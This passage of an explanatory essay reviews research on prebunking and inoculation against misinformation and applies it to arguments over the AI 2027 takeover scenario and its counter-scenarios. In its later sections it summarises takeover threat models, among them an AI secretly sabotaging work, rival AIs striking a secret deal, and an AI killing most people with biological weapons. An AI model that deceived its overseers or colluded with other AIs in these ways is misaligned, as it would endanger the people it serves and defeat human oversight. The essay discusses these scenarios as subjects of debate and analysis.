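An inoculation is itself a persuasive message, so if a warning can help people resist persuasion, it should also help them resist an inoculation. John Banas and Gregory Miller tested this in *Inducing resistance to conspiracy theory propaganda* (2013). Their attack message came from *Loose Change: Final Cut*, a 2007 film that argues the US government was involved in the attacks of 11 September 2001.

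Before the film, some participants read an inoculation. One version answered the film's factual claims, and another explained the faults in its reasoning. Both made people more resistant to the film, and the factual version worked better. Other participants first read a metainoculation, a warning that someone was about to try to inoculate them. This warning weakened the inoculation's protection.

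In this case the people who read the metainoculation were worse off, because the film was wrong and the inoculation was right. But the same method would help readers if the inoculation were written to protect a false belief.

Both versions could arise with AI. A columnist could tell readers that *AI 2027* raises the charge of hype in its opening paragraph so that they will ignore anyone who makes it later. A supporter of *AI 2027* could say that a counter-scenario presents a weak version of the takeover story so that the real one will seem familiar and silly. Either remark might be fair, but it could also lead a reader to give a good reply less weight than it deserves.

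### Prebunking election rumours with AI

One of the larger experiments concerns American elections, where the parties disagree sharply about the facts. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in the preprint *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, surveyed 4,293 registered US voters in August 2024 and questioned 82% of them again about a week later. *Royal Society Open Science* later published the paper, and Washington University in St. Louis announced the results in October 2026 in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026).

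The researchers assigned each voter one of five rumours about voter fraud, inaccurate voter rolls, hacking, suspicious shifts in late vote counts, or faulty voting machines. Half of the voters read a short prebunking article about their rumour, written by Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It warned them that political actors spread false claims about elections, gave an exaggerated example and refuted it with facts from a US government security agency. The other half read an article about remote work and city planning. Everyone then read an article promoting the rumour, adapted from the right-wing news site Breitbart. (A press account, Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation*, describes the rumour as coming first, but in the experiment the prebunking did.)

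Voters rated their confidence that the rumour was true from 0 to 10. After the Breitbart article, the average rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among voters who had not received the prebunking and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 among those who had. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Linegar and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.55 points.

In a 2025 presentation of the same experiment, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2025), in *Prebunking Elections Rumors*, gave the averages by party.

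| Voters | With prebunking | Without prebunking | Difference in movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 2.67 → 2.82 | 2.60 → 3.30 | 0.55 |
| Independents | 4.52 → 4.44 | 4.76 → 5.09 | 0.41 |
| Republicans | 7.28 → 6.99 | 7.26 → 7.51 | 0.54 |

The benefit was nearly identical for Democrats and Republicans, but it arose differently. Most Democrats doubted the rumours to begin with, and the prebunking stopped the Breitbart article from changing that, which is protective inoculation. Most Republicans leaned towards believing the rumours, but those who read the prebunking ended up believing them less than they had at the start, even though they had just read an article supporting the rumour. This therapeutic effect must be at least partly direct persuasion, since resistance to the article alone would at best have kept them at their starting level of 7.28.

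Confidence in the national vote count fared much worse, falling by 0.37 points without prebunking and 0.17 with it. The raw averages suggest that Republicans gained less than other voters on this question, but the difference disappears after adjusting for each person's initial confidence. The researchers found no sign that prebunking backfired in any party.

Prebunking also helped more when the attack was more persuasive. The article about voter rolls raised belief by 1.01 points among people without prebunking and by only 0.05 among people with it. The article about late vote counts persuaded nobody, so prebunking had nothing to prevent.

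A week later, the adjusted effect of prebunking on belief in the rumour had shrunk from 0.55 points to 0.17, and its effect on confidence in the national count was no longer significant. But the effect of the Breitbart articles had faded too. Belief among the returning voters who had not read the prebunking averaged 4.87, almost the same as their original 4.82, so there was little left for prebunking to prevent, and the smaller effect doesn't show that the protection had worn off. The remaining effect came mostly from a small drop in belief, from 4.80 to 4.70, among people who had read the prebunking.

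The university's announcement stresses that articles written by AI alone worked as well as articles with human help. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the human reviewers worked on only one of the five rumours, so the effect of their help can't be separated from differences between the rumours. But the AI-written articles clearly did work, and there is no obvious reason why the same method couldn't produce inoculations that defend a false claim as easily as a true one.

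Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) ran a second experiment in the last days before the 2024 election, described in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*. They gave 5,432 voters either an article or a conversation with a chatbot, and surveyed most of them again once the result was known. Both formats reduced belief in the rumours immediately and after the election, and the article did about as well as the chatbot. Belief also fell in rumours that the prebunking hadn't covered, which modestly supports McGuire's idea that a refutation can protect people against novel arguments. Trust in the election rose only before the vote. Afterwards it probably depended more on who had won, since supporters of the winning side tend to trust the count.

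### Readers who are undecided, worried or sceptical

None of these experiments used stories about AI, so everything that follows is inference.

The safest prediction is that reading a defence of what they already think will make people less responsive to later opposing arguments. A sceptic who reads a counter-scenario is like the Democrats in the election study. The counter-scenario will hardly change the sceptic's estimate, but reading *AI 2027* afterwards should raise it less than it otherwise would. Worried readers who start with *AI 2027* should likewise be less swayed by its critics. If the effect were as large as in the election study, it would be about five points on a scale from 0 to 100 on the day, and under two points a week later.

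Readers who start with the side they disagree with are harder to predict. The Republicans in the election study moved towards the prebunking, and the opponents in the biotechnology study became less responsive to later attacks, but in the vaccine study a specific refutation seems to have backfired with opponents. A worried reader who reads a counter-scenario first will probably become slightly less worried, and a sceptic who reads *AI 2027* first will probably become slightly more worried. But a text that ridicules its readers' existing view could easily push them the other way.

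Undecided readers have no belief to protect, so the first text they read can only persuade them. Going by the soda tax experiment, a strong reply a week later could cancel most of its effect. This should hold whichever story comes first.

Narrow claims will probably hold up better than broad ones, as they did with climate change and elections. A counter-scenario might give readers a lasting answer to *AI 2027*'s claim that investors would stay patient for a year, but hardly change what they think about takeover as a whole. Even that may be optimistic, because the climate and election researchers could cite near-unanimous agreement among scientists or a hand recount of five million ballots, and neither side of the argument about AI takeover has comparable evidence.

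## Better discernment or more suspicion

The election articles in the last section each refuted one rumour, so every new rumour needs a new article. Researchers have tried to avoid this by teaching people to recognise manipulation techniques that recur in many false claims, such as scapegoating or inventing fake experts. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, give another reason to teach techniques. The facts in a political dispute are often hard to establish, but it is much easier to tell whether a post attacks a person instead of an argument.

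Teaching readers how people mislead others may make them distrust honest people too. Psychologists have been arguing since 2023 about whether prebunking does this. The answer matters for AI stories because a reader who has become more suspicious of everything can look a lot like one whose judgment has improved.

### A game and five videos

*Bad News* is a free browser game in which the player tries to gain followers by producing fake news, and loses if their credibility meter reaches zero (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023, *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*). The player practises six techniques: impersonating people, using emotional language, turning groups against each other, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. The game takes about 15 minutes, and people have played it more than a million times.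 Its designers, Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, hoped that players would recognise these techniques later.

They first tested it in 2019 with a voluntary survey inside the game. Players rated the reliability of three fake items and two true ones before and after playing. Ratings of the fake items fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, and ratings of the true items hardly moved. There was no comparison group, and the players had chosen the game themselves. Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, fixed both problems with a randomised experiment and found a similar benefit, with Cohen's *d* of 0.60. (Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.)

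Roozenbeek's team also worked with Jigsaw, a unit of Google, on five 90-second videos, each about one technique. Each video opens with a warning, explains the technique and gives harmless examples, such as one from the cartoon *Family Guy*. The team tested each video on about 1,080 Americans, around half of whom watched a video about freezer burn instead. Everyone then rated ten invented social media posts, each shown at random either in a version that used the technique or in a similar version that didn't. The table shows how much each video increased the gap between people's ratings of the two versions (Cohen's *d*).

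| Technique | Recognising the technique | Judging what to trust | Choosing what to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The videos taught people to recognise techniques, but had much less effect on what people would trust or share. Three of the smallest effects (on sharing for incoherence, and on trust and sharing for scapegoating) could be due to chance. Ordinary readers also get no prompt to look for techniques. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested lessons about emotional language in a more realistic setting and found little effect, in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*.

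Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, one on emotional language and one on false dichotomies. About 967,000 people watched at least 30 seconds of one, and each view cost about five cents. Within a day, YouTube showed some of these viewers one headline each and asked which technique it contained. One of the headlines was a claim that caffeine either keeps you awake for four hours or has no effect at all. The researchers collected 22,632 answers, about half of them from similar users who had not seen either video.

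Viewers did slightly better, with an effect of 0.09 on Cohen's *h*, a measure for comparing proportions. If half of the people who hadn't seen a video answered correctly, about 54.5% of viewers would have. Roozenbeek and colleagues had decided in advance that 0.10 was the smallest effect they would care about, so the result fell just short. The video about false dichotomies had a larger effect (0.13) than the one about emotional language (0.05).

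A small effect may still be worth five cents. The bigger problem is that every headline in the YouTube test contained a manipulation technique, so a viewer who had just learned about false dichotomies and now saw them everywhere would have scored very well.

### Hits and false alarms

Signal detection theory was developed to deal with this problem. According to Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation*, a newsletter article about the prebunking dispute, it grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator who reports every blip as a plane will never miss a plane, but will also often send up fighters when no plane is there.

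Two numbers describe a reader's performance. *H* is the share of unreliable items that the reader calls unreliable (hits), and *F* is the share of reliable items that the reader calls unreliable (false alarms). The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.70) is about 0.52. Discernment and response bias are then

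d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

A higher d′ means the reader is better at telling unreliable items from reliable ones. A lower c means the reader is more willing to call any item unreliable. Suppose a reader starts with 60% hits and 30% false alarms, then takes a course in manipulation techniques.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
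| After, with better discernment | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| After, with only more suspicion | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | −0.14 |

Both versions of the course raise hits from 60% to 70%, so a test with only unreliable items would give the same result for both. In the bottom row, the reader has become more willing to call items unreliable but no better at telling reliable items from unreliable ones.

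How much harm this does depends on how common unreliable items are. Suppose 10 of the 100 items someone reads in a week are unreliable. Before the course, the reader catches 6 of these and wrongly rejects 27 of the 90 reliable ones. If the course only makes the reader more suspicious, they then catch 7 and wrongly reject 36, so they lose nine more reliable items to catch one more unreliable one. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, worry about this because most people see far more true news than false.

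Someone who believes nearly everything may need to be more suspicious, though. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng point out in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions* that people fall for misinformation for different reasons, and they argue that the remedy should fit the reason.

Many studies instead use a simpler measure of discernment, subtracting the average rating of unreliable items from the average rating of reliable ones. Suspicion can change this difference too. A very trusting reader with the same d′ of 0.78 might label 20% of unreliable items and about 5% of reliable items as unreliable, a gap of 15 points. If this reader becomes more suspicious and the rates rise to 60% and 30%, the gap doubles to 30 points with no change in d′.

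*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies with 42,530 participants and found that inoculation improved discernment by *d* = 0.20. There is reason for caution about that figure, because it comes from difference scores, which only 12 of the studies supplied. Inoculated people also rated real information as more credible, which general suspicion would not produce.

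### Three analyses that disagree

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed data from five papers about *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a five-minute game about Covid-19 misinformation. They measured discernment as the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a better rating than a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing would score 50%. This measure, called the area under the ROC curve, relies on fewer assumptions than d′. They measured suspicion on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean more suspicion.

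Among the people who played *Bad News* in the 2020 randomised experiment, discernment rose from 73% to 75%, which could easily be chance, while suspicion rose from 0.07 to 0.24. In another experiment, discernment stayed at 88% and suspicion rose from −0.16 to 0.14. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that when the true and fake items were comparable, the games made players more suspicious but no more discerning.

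The largest dataset, with 13,564 players from the original 2019 survey, did show some improvement, from 88% to 91%. Seabrooke and colleagues discount it because the survey's researchers had made up the fake items but taken the true ones from major news events that many players already knew about. A player who became more suspicious of everything uncertain would still know the famous stories were true, and so would seem to have become more discerning.

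Another exception was a 2023 study by Iyengar and colleagues, in which 1,002 Indian participants scored clearly higher on discernment after playing *Bad News* (*d* = 0.45). But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke's team therefore repeated the study with 150 Indian adults and swapped the two sets for half of them. Discernment was 73% before the game and 72% after it. Suspicion didn't change significantly either, so this experiment supports neither side's main claim. It was too small to detect a slight improvement, had no comparison group and used only two true headlines in each test.

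In October 2025 the inoculation researchers Simchon, Zipori and colleagues published a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, covering 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos improved discernment and that neither made people more suspicious overall.

*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint covering 30 experiments and 30,530 participants, reaches the opposite conclusion. It found that inoculation made people more inclined to judge information false but no better at telling true from false. Media literacy lessons had the same effect. Paying people for correct answers was the only approach that improved discernment without making people more suspicious.

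| | 2023 reanalysis | 33 experiments | 30 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people received | *Bad News* or *Go Viral!* | Inoculation games and videos | Mostly media literacy lessons and other methods |
| Where the data came from | Five papers by inoculation researchers | The inoculation researchers' own experiments | A search of the wider literature |
| Discernment | No better with comparable items | Better | No better |
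| Suspicion | More | No more | More |

The preprint *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions* mainly provides evidence about ways of fighting misinformation other than inoculation. Its supplement shows that about 17,200 of the 30,530 participants received some treatment. Of these, only 2,711 had inoculation alone and another 1,466 had inoculation with feedback, while nearly half had media literacy lessons. Only 729 of the 19,260 participants in the main analysis had inoculation.

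The statistical models also differ. Simchon and colleagues used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates all the experiments together and pulls unusual results from small experiments towards the average. The preprint used a network meta-analysis, which can rank treatments that nobody has tested directly against each other. This analysis also required sorting people's ratings into "true" and "false". Where a scale had a midpoint, it treated midpoint answers as missing and dropped the people who gave them. This excluded more than a quarter of participants, which could distort the results if prebunking affects how often people choose the midpoint.

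Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Van der Linden, an author of the 33-experiment analysis, co-designed *Bad News* and has built much of his career on inoculation. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham declared no conflicts of interest, but they have a published criticism to defend and have promoted a rival method, in which people learn from examples with feedback. The inoculation researchers have at least taken the criticism seriously. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), a team that includes Roozenbeek and van der Linden, acknowledged in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* that the games might affect ratings of real news, and they added exercises to prevent it. In one of their experiments, the exercises roughly halved the increase in suspicion but improved discernment by only *d* = 0.06.

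Stafford was impressed by the 33-experiment analysis because its data were open and its plan was published in advance. It moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works, but he still had doubts because all the data came from one extended research group. If the experiments share a flaw, such as fake items with unrealistically clear signs of being fake, combining them doesn't remove it.

The choice of posts in these tests gives a specific reason to suspect something like this. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022) explain in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* that researchers mainly chose the misinformation posts because they used a particular technique, whether or not they were strictly false. Someone who has just learned that emotional language is a warning sign will be better at separating emotional posts from plain ones. This is a real skill,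 but it only helps them tell true news from false if false news uses the technique more. Seabrooke and colleagues cite research that found highly polarised coverage in reputable newspapers, and polarisation is one of the six techniques in *Bad News*.

The videos probably help people separate posts that use a technique from posts that don't. The evidence that *Bad News* helps people separate true news from false is much weaker, and in several experiments the game clearly made them more suspicious.

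### How long the effects last

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) followed up all three formats in five experiments with 11,759 participants. The text inoculated readers against the climate petition from the last section, the game was *Bad News*, and the video was the one about emotional language. The table gives the advantage of inoculated people over the comparison group (Cohen's *d*).

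| Format | Same day | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be chance) | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | – | 0.23 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because each format had its own test. The game's figures come only from ratings of misinformation, so they may partly reflect added suspicion. The video's effect lasted in the experiment shown here, but Maertens and colleagues write that video effects lost significance within two weeks without a booster, so how long it lasts is uncertain.

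On average, the effects faded fastest at first, which is how people forget most things. This pattern doesn't fit McGuire's idea that protection against novel arguments grows for a few days, though these experiments don't test such arguments separately.

Maertens and colleagues then compared three booster videos, which people watched nine days after the original. One repeated the original, one only reminded people that misinformation was a threat, and one reviewed the technique without the threat. After 29 days, the advantage over the comparison group was 0.23 with no booster, 0.25 with the repeat, 0.26 with the threat reminder and 0.44 with the review of the technique. The researchers concluded that memory matters most, and that motivation helps mainly by making people remember more.

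Some of the researchers' results complicate this. The repeated video improved people's memory of the lesson slightly more than the review did, yet it barely improved their performance. The threat reminder had almost no effect on how motivated people felt 20 days later. It may have failed because it created no lasting sense of threat, which would leave open whether threat matters.

In August 2026 PERIL, an American research group that studies extremism, published results from two more experiments. *Countering Antisemitic Manipulation Online* describes the group's short videos about techniques used in antisemitic propaganda. PERIL tested the videos on more than 6,000 American adults. In one experiment, it showed videos about manufactured doubt, a technique common in Holocaust denial, then asked 2,394 people to spot the technique in new posts that had nothing to do with Jews.

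Right after the video, 72% of viewers spotted it, compared with 43% of people who had watched nothing. The figures were 72% and 58% two weeks later, and 75% and 63% after four and a half weeks. The gap shrank from 29 points to 12 only because the comparison group improved, presumably because they had learned from taking the same kind of test several times. By the end, 57% of the viewers couldn't remember the video they had watched, yet they still did better than people who had never seen one, so they may have remembered the lesson.

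PERIL reports that a stricter check ruled out that viewers were calling everything manipulative, but its brief gives no false alarm rates. More importantly, the second experiment showed that people can get much better at spotting a manipulative technique while becoming slightly more inclined to believe the claim it supports. A video about collective blame raised the share of people who spotted that technique from 66% to 87%, but it also made the claim that all Jews are responsible for the Israeli government's actions seem slightly more credible. A retest confirmed the increase in credibility.

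### Warnings before a conversation with a chatbot

Prebunking usually prepares people for posts and articles, but persuasion increasingly takes place in conversation with AI. In *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, Komissarov (2026) proposes teaching students about chatbots' errors and flattery by letting them experience these first-hand, but the evidence so far is informal classroom observation. Orchinik and Rand (September 2026) tested a simple warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*.

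Participants rated their opinion on a political topic from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot for at least three exchanges, and then rated their opinion again. In one experiment they discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and in the other they discussed one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue against the participant's view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle. Before the conversation, some participants read a few sentences explaining that developers or users can prompt an AI to persuade, and that it may present information selectively.

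People who got no warning moved about 8 points towards the chatbot's position on average. The warning cut that movement by 48%, give or take about 11 percentage points. Some of the 8 points may not have been persuasion, because people who give an extreme answer once often give a milder one the next time. If so, the warning blocked more than half of the real persuasion. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference.

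This bare warning worked well at helping people resist persuasion, but the experiments can't show whether it improved discernment. Orchinik and Rand chose topics with reasonable arguments on both sides, and didn't measure whether warned people rejected the chatbot's bad arguments more than its good ones. Trust in AI in general hardly fell, which suggests the warning didn't make people much more suspicious of AI overall, but a person can go on trusting AI and still ignore a good argument in one conversation. The researchers say the warning's effect on accurate or helpful AI persuasion needs further study. The same uncertainty would apply to a warning that a takeover narrative or a counter-scenario gives only one side.

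### Discernment when nobody knows the answer

To calculate d′, someone has to decide which items are unreliable. Fact-checkers can do this for a headline about a past election, but nobody can yet do it for a prediction about AI takeover.

One way round this is to label items by technique, as Roozenbeek and colleagues did with their posts. But for AI futures, the choice of technique could easily favour one side. A takeover narrative that ends with the death of almost everyone is bound to contain more emotional material than a story about the gradual adoption of office software. A course on emotional language would therefore make readers judge takeover narratives more harshly, and a course on personal attacks would do the same for critics who accuse AI companies of hype. Neither course would teach readers anything about which future is more likely. The two endings of *AI 2027* might look like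 a false dichotomy to someone who had just watched the YouTube video, although *AI 2027* never claimed that these were the only possibilities.

A better test would use arguments instead of predictions. Researchers could collect strong and weak arguments for each side and ask readers to sort them. The weak ones might include the complaint that *AI 2027* promised AGI in 2027 and the claim that a takeover must be coming because everything looks fine. The strong ones might include the point that any long, detailed story is improbable and the reply that slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't prevent acceleration inside one company. *H* would then be the share of weak arguments that a reader calls weak, and *F* the share of strong arguments called weak.

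Researchers would have to score the two sides separately. Suppose Ruth, a librarian, at first calls 60% of weak arguments and 30% of strong ones weak, whichever side they support. After reading a counter-scenario, she calls 70% of the weak arguments for takeover weak, but also 40% of the strong ones. For the critics' arguments, the figures fall to 49% and 21%. Her d′ is still 0.78 on each side. Averaged over both sides, her figures are about 60% and 31%, so she seems not to have changed, even though she has become more suspicious of arguments for takeover and more trusting of the critics' arguments.

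Judges from both camps would have to agree on the labels before any reader took the test. They would probably agree more easily about errors of reasoning than about how quickly AI will improve, so the test would leave out much of what the two sides disagree about.

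## Whether a counter-scenario counts as an inoculation

Ruth, the librarian in the last example, became more suspicious of arguments for AI takeover after reading a counter-scenario. That could happen even if the counter-scenario never answered any of those arguments. A story in which AI spreads slowly and people fix its mistakes gives readers another future to picture, but it doesn't have to show what is wrong with the first one. Such a counter-scenario is closer to a supportive defence, which only gives reasons for a belief, than to an inoculation. Supportive defences did little to protect people in McGuire's experiments or in the Dutch replication.

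### What it would need to contain

To count as an inoculation, a counter-scenario must state an argument for takeover in a form its supporters would recognise and explain why the argument fails. In theory, it should also create threat.

A writer can do all of this inside a story. Suppose a character warns that thousands of copies of one AI will soon do decades of research in a year, and the year then passes quietly. Readers learn only that the writer disagrees, because an invented event isn't evidence. But if the writer explains that the copies kept having the same ideas, so that thousands of them produced only about as much as ten people, readers have a refutation, though possibly a wrong one, that they can use when they read *AI 2027*.

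### Replies to *AI 2027*

*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, a counter-scenario that appeared within a week of *AI 2027*, contains a very similar passage. A Chinese company hopes that thousands of copies of its model will work like thousands of extra researchers, but the copies think too much alike. The staff compare them to about ten extremely fast colleagues, and research speeds up only threefold.

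The rest of the story contains almost no refutation. Its author accepts most of *AI 2027*'s technical assumptions and changes the politics. A trade war ruins most AI companies. China invades Taiwan in late 2026, and engineers there destroy the world's most important chip factory to keep it from China. A replacement would take more than four years to build, so by the end of 2027 AI progress has nearly stopped. The author calls this path semi-plausible but doesn't think it's the most likely.

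A counter-scenario in which the loss of a chip factory holds AI back could easily backfire as a defence against *AI 2027*. Anyone who accepts it also accepts that AI will be slightly better than people at most computer work by early 2027, and that a chip shortage is the main thing preventing much stronger AI. If the factory is still standing when they read *AI 2027*, they have lost most of their reason to doubt it.

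Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, did nearly the reverse in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He set aside how soon superhuman AI will arrive and whether it would be dangerous by default, and disputed the last steps of the race ending. He quoted the passage in which the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, then listed technologies that would hinder such an attack. Better air filtering might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, alerting infected people immediately by 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together these would cut the spread by a factor of 18 (4 × 3 × 1.5), which Buterin thinks would stop even measles from spreading.

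He makes similar arguments about hacking and mass persuasion. Software developers could use the same AI bug-finders as attackers and fix the bugs before release, and people could use their own AI to check what they are told. More generally, he objects that one AI in the story becomes almost godlike while everyone else's defences do not improve, even though cancer is cured by 2029 in the same scenario.

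This is close to a textbook refutational defence, but Buterin leaves one important step unanswered. His protections work only if the AI doesn't already control the local authorities who run them, and he says it might or might not. In *AI 2027* the leading American and Chinese systems make a secret deal, and a reader who expects the second-best AI to protect people from the best one will have no reply to that.

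*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is an essay, not a story. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people will adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous, and that AI can't learn quickly about things that require experiments on people. They predict that it won't do much better than trained humans at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also state and answer some opposing arguments. One is the popular picture of AI climbing past humans on a ladder of intelligence, as humans passed other animals. They reply that intelligence has no single scale, and that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters instead. The essay therefore mixes supportive and refutational material, the combination that protected McGuire's students best against novel arguments.

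The response from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, is an inoculation in the other direction, at least for a worried reader who hasn't yet read Narayanan and Kapoor. The group picks out six of their theses:

- Advanced AI will spread slowly.
- AI progress has strict speed limits.
- Superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible.
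- People can manage the risk by controlling AI, without first making sure that it shares their goals.
- Policymakers can give "speculative" risks a low priority.
- Nobody needs to prepare yet for risks that are far off.

For each thesis, the AI Futures Project quotes the essay, sometimes for several paragraphs, and then replies. Narayanan and Kapoor support their thesis of slow spread by pointing to criminal justice and medicine, where decades-old statistical methods still dominate. The group answers that the boldest users set the pace, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor support their thesis of speed limits by noting that self-driving cars took more than two decades. The group replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so nothing shows that AI must always need so much data.

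Some replies come from people who find *AI 2027* too hopeful. One is *Thoughts on AI 2027*, by a writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for warning that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. The writer agrees with most of the plot but disputes details month by month, expecting, for example, several closely matched companies instead of one clear leader. The writer also asks for what amounts to prebunking. The writer thinks some unlikely event will probably slow things down, so people will look back and call the forecast too fast, and wishes *AI 2027* had predicted this backlash more visibly.

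Calling AI risk a hoax doesn't belong with any of these. It warns people that someone is deceiving them, but gives them no argument to recognise and no answer to it. It might still make people harder to persuade, as bare warnings sometimes do. The same is true of telling people that every sceptic of AI risk is in denial.

The table shows which arguments someone would have an answer to if they read one of these texts first and an opposing one later.

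| Read first | Read later | Same arguments | Novel arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* | *AI 2027* | Copies of one AI can replace thousands of researchers | Rapid self-improvement with plenty of chips; secret sabotage by the AI; the final attack |
| *My response to AI 2027* | *AI 2027* | Biological weapons, hacking and mass persuasion would defeat humanity | How soon AI becomes superhuman; why it would turn on people; the bargain between rival AIs |
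| *AI as Normal Technology* | *AI 2027* | The ladder of intelligence; AI research that speeds itself up; superhuman persuasion | Use by AI companies, officials and the military is enough |
| AI Futures Project's reply | Any critic | The six theses | Defences will improve too; a war could cut off chips |
| MIRI's reply | Any critic | The forecast was too fast | Speed limits on learning from people; stronger defences |
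| "It's a hoax" | *AI 2027* | None | All of them |

### How stories persuade

*AI 2027* is a story, and people may not argue with a story the way they argue with an essay. In 2000, the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock described "transportation", a state in which readers are so absorbed in a story that they pay more attention to it than to their surroundings. People usually start thinking of objections when they notice that someone is trying to persuade them. Oschatz and Marker (2020) explain in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* that absorbed readers may not notice the attempt, so they don't start objecting.

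If this is right, it is a problem for inoculation. Someone could learn several good answers to *AI 2027* from a counter-scenario, then read *AI 2027* without thinking to use them, because they want to know what Agent-4 does next.

It is less certain that stories persuade better than plain argument. Oschatz and Marker combined 14 studies in which people received either one story or one non-story message. Stories had a greater effect on attitudes and intentions, immediately and at a later follow-up, but not on beliefs. An estimate of how likely an AI takeover is would count as a belief. So *AI 2027* might make readers more worried and more supportive of regulation than an essay would, without changing their estimate any more than the essay would.

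Other reviews give different answers. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that stories increased people's sense of risk and their intention to act, while the effect of statistics on attitudes depended more on the circumstances. A health meta-analysis described in *Vaccine communication* found that stories changed attitudes and behaviour when people heard or watched them, but had no significant effect in print. That would count against *AI 2027*, since most of its audience reads it, though it is more gripping than most health leaflets.

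Stories have no clear advantage for correcting mistakes either. Ecker, Butler and Hamby (2020), in *You don't have to tell a story!*, ran three experiments with a total of 2,279 people. In one, participants read that arson had caused a wildfire, and then read a correction. Some read only that a fallen, rotten power pole had started the fire. Others read how a fire chief inspected the scene, found the pole and worked out what had happened. The story version did no better, immediately or two days later. It also did no better in the third experiment, on controversial claims, where stories should have helped most by lowering resistance.

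But these corrections were short. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a review from December 2025, suggests that experiments like this find nothing because brief messages give people too little to get absorbed in. It also notes that studies with better results often tested a story against no correction, so they can't show that the story format helped. A full-length counter-scenario would avoid the first problem, but nobody has shown that it would correct a mistaken reader better than a plain list of objections.

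### Stories as defences and as attacks

A few experiments have tested stories directly against inoculations. *Protective Message Strategies Against Binge Drinking Among College Students* (Parker, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 135 students at three American universities. The researchers measured the students' attitudes to binge drinking, then a week later gave each student a story against it, an inoculation or an unrelated control message. A week after that, the students received a message in favour of binge drinking, either a story or an argument.

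The story absorbed its readers, as the researchers had intended, but protected them no better than the control message did. The inoculation protected them better than both. Attacks written as stories were more persuasive than attacks written as arguments. With three defences and two kinds of attack, each combination had only about 22 students, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the story. But *The effects of inoculation and narrative messages on texting and driving* (Geegan, Ivanov and colleagues, 2023) reports the same ranking on another topic, with inoculation ahead of both the story and the control. The same five researchers worked on both studies, so this is weaker confirmation than a result from an independent team would be.

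If these results carry over to AI, the worst case for sceptics is to read a story that supports their view without refuting the opposing one, and then to be challenged by another story, such as *AI 2027*. For worried readers, the equivalent would be a takeover narrative that never mentions its critics, followed by a vivid account of an AI boom that fizzled out.

A much larger Australian experiment produced results more favorable to stories. Scully, Brennan and colleagues (2017), in *Competing with big business*, assigned 6,000 adults to hear one of five mock radio segments about taxing sugary drinks or alcohol, or about banning their makers from sponsoring sport. One group heard only that obesity or alcohol was a serious problem. The other four also heard arguments for the policy, either alone, with an inoculation, with a mother's story about trying to protect her teenage daughter, or with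 both. About two weeks later, 3,285 of the participants returned and heard an industry spokesperson attack the policy. The table shows how much more each of the other groups supported the policy than the first group did, on a seven-point scale.

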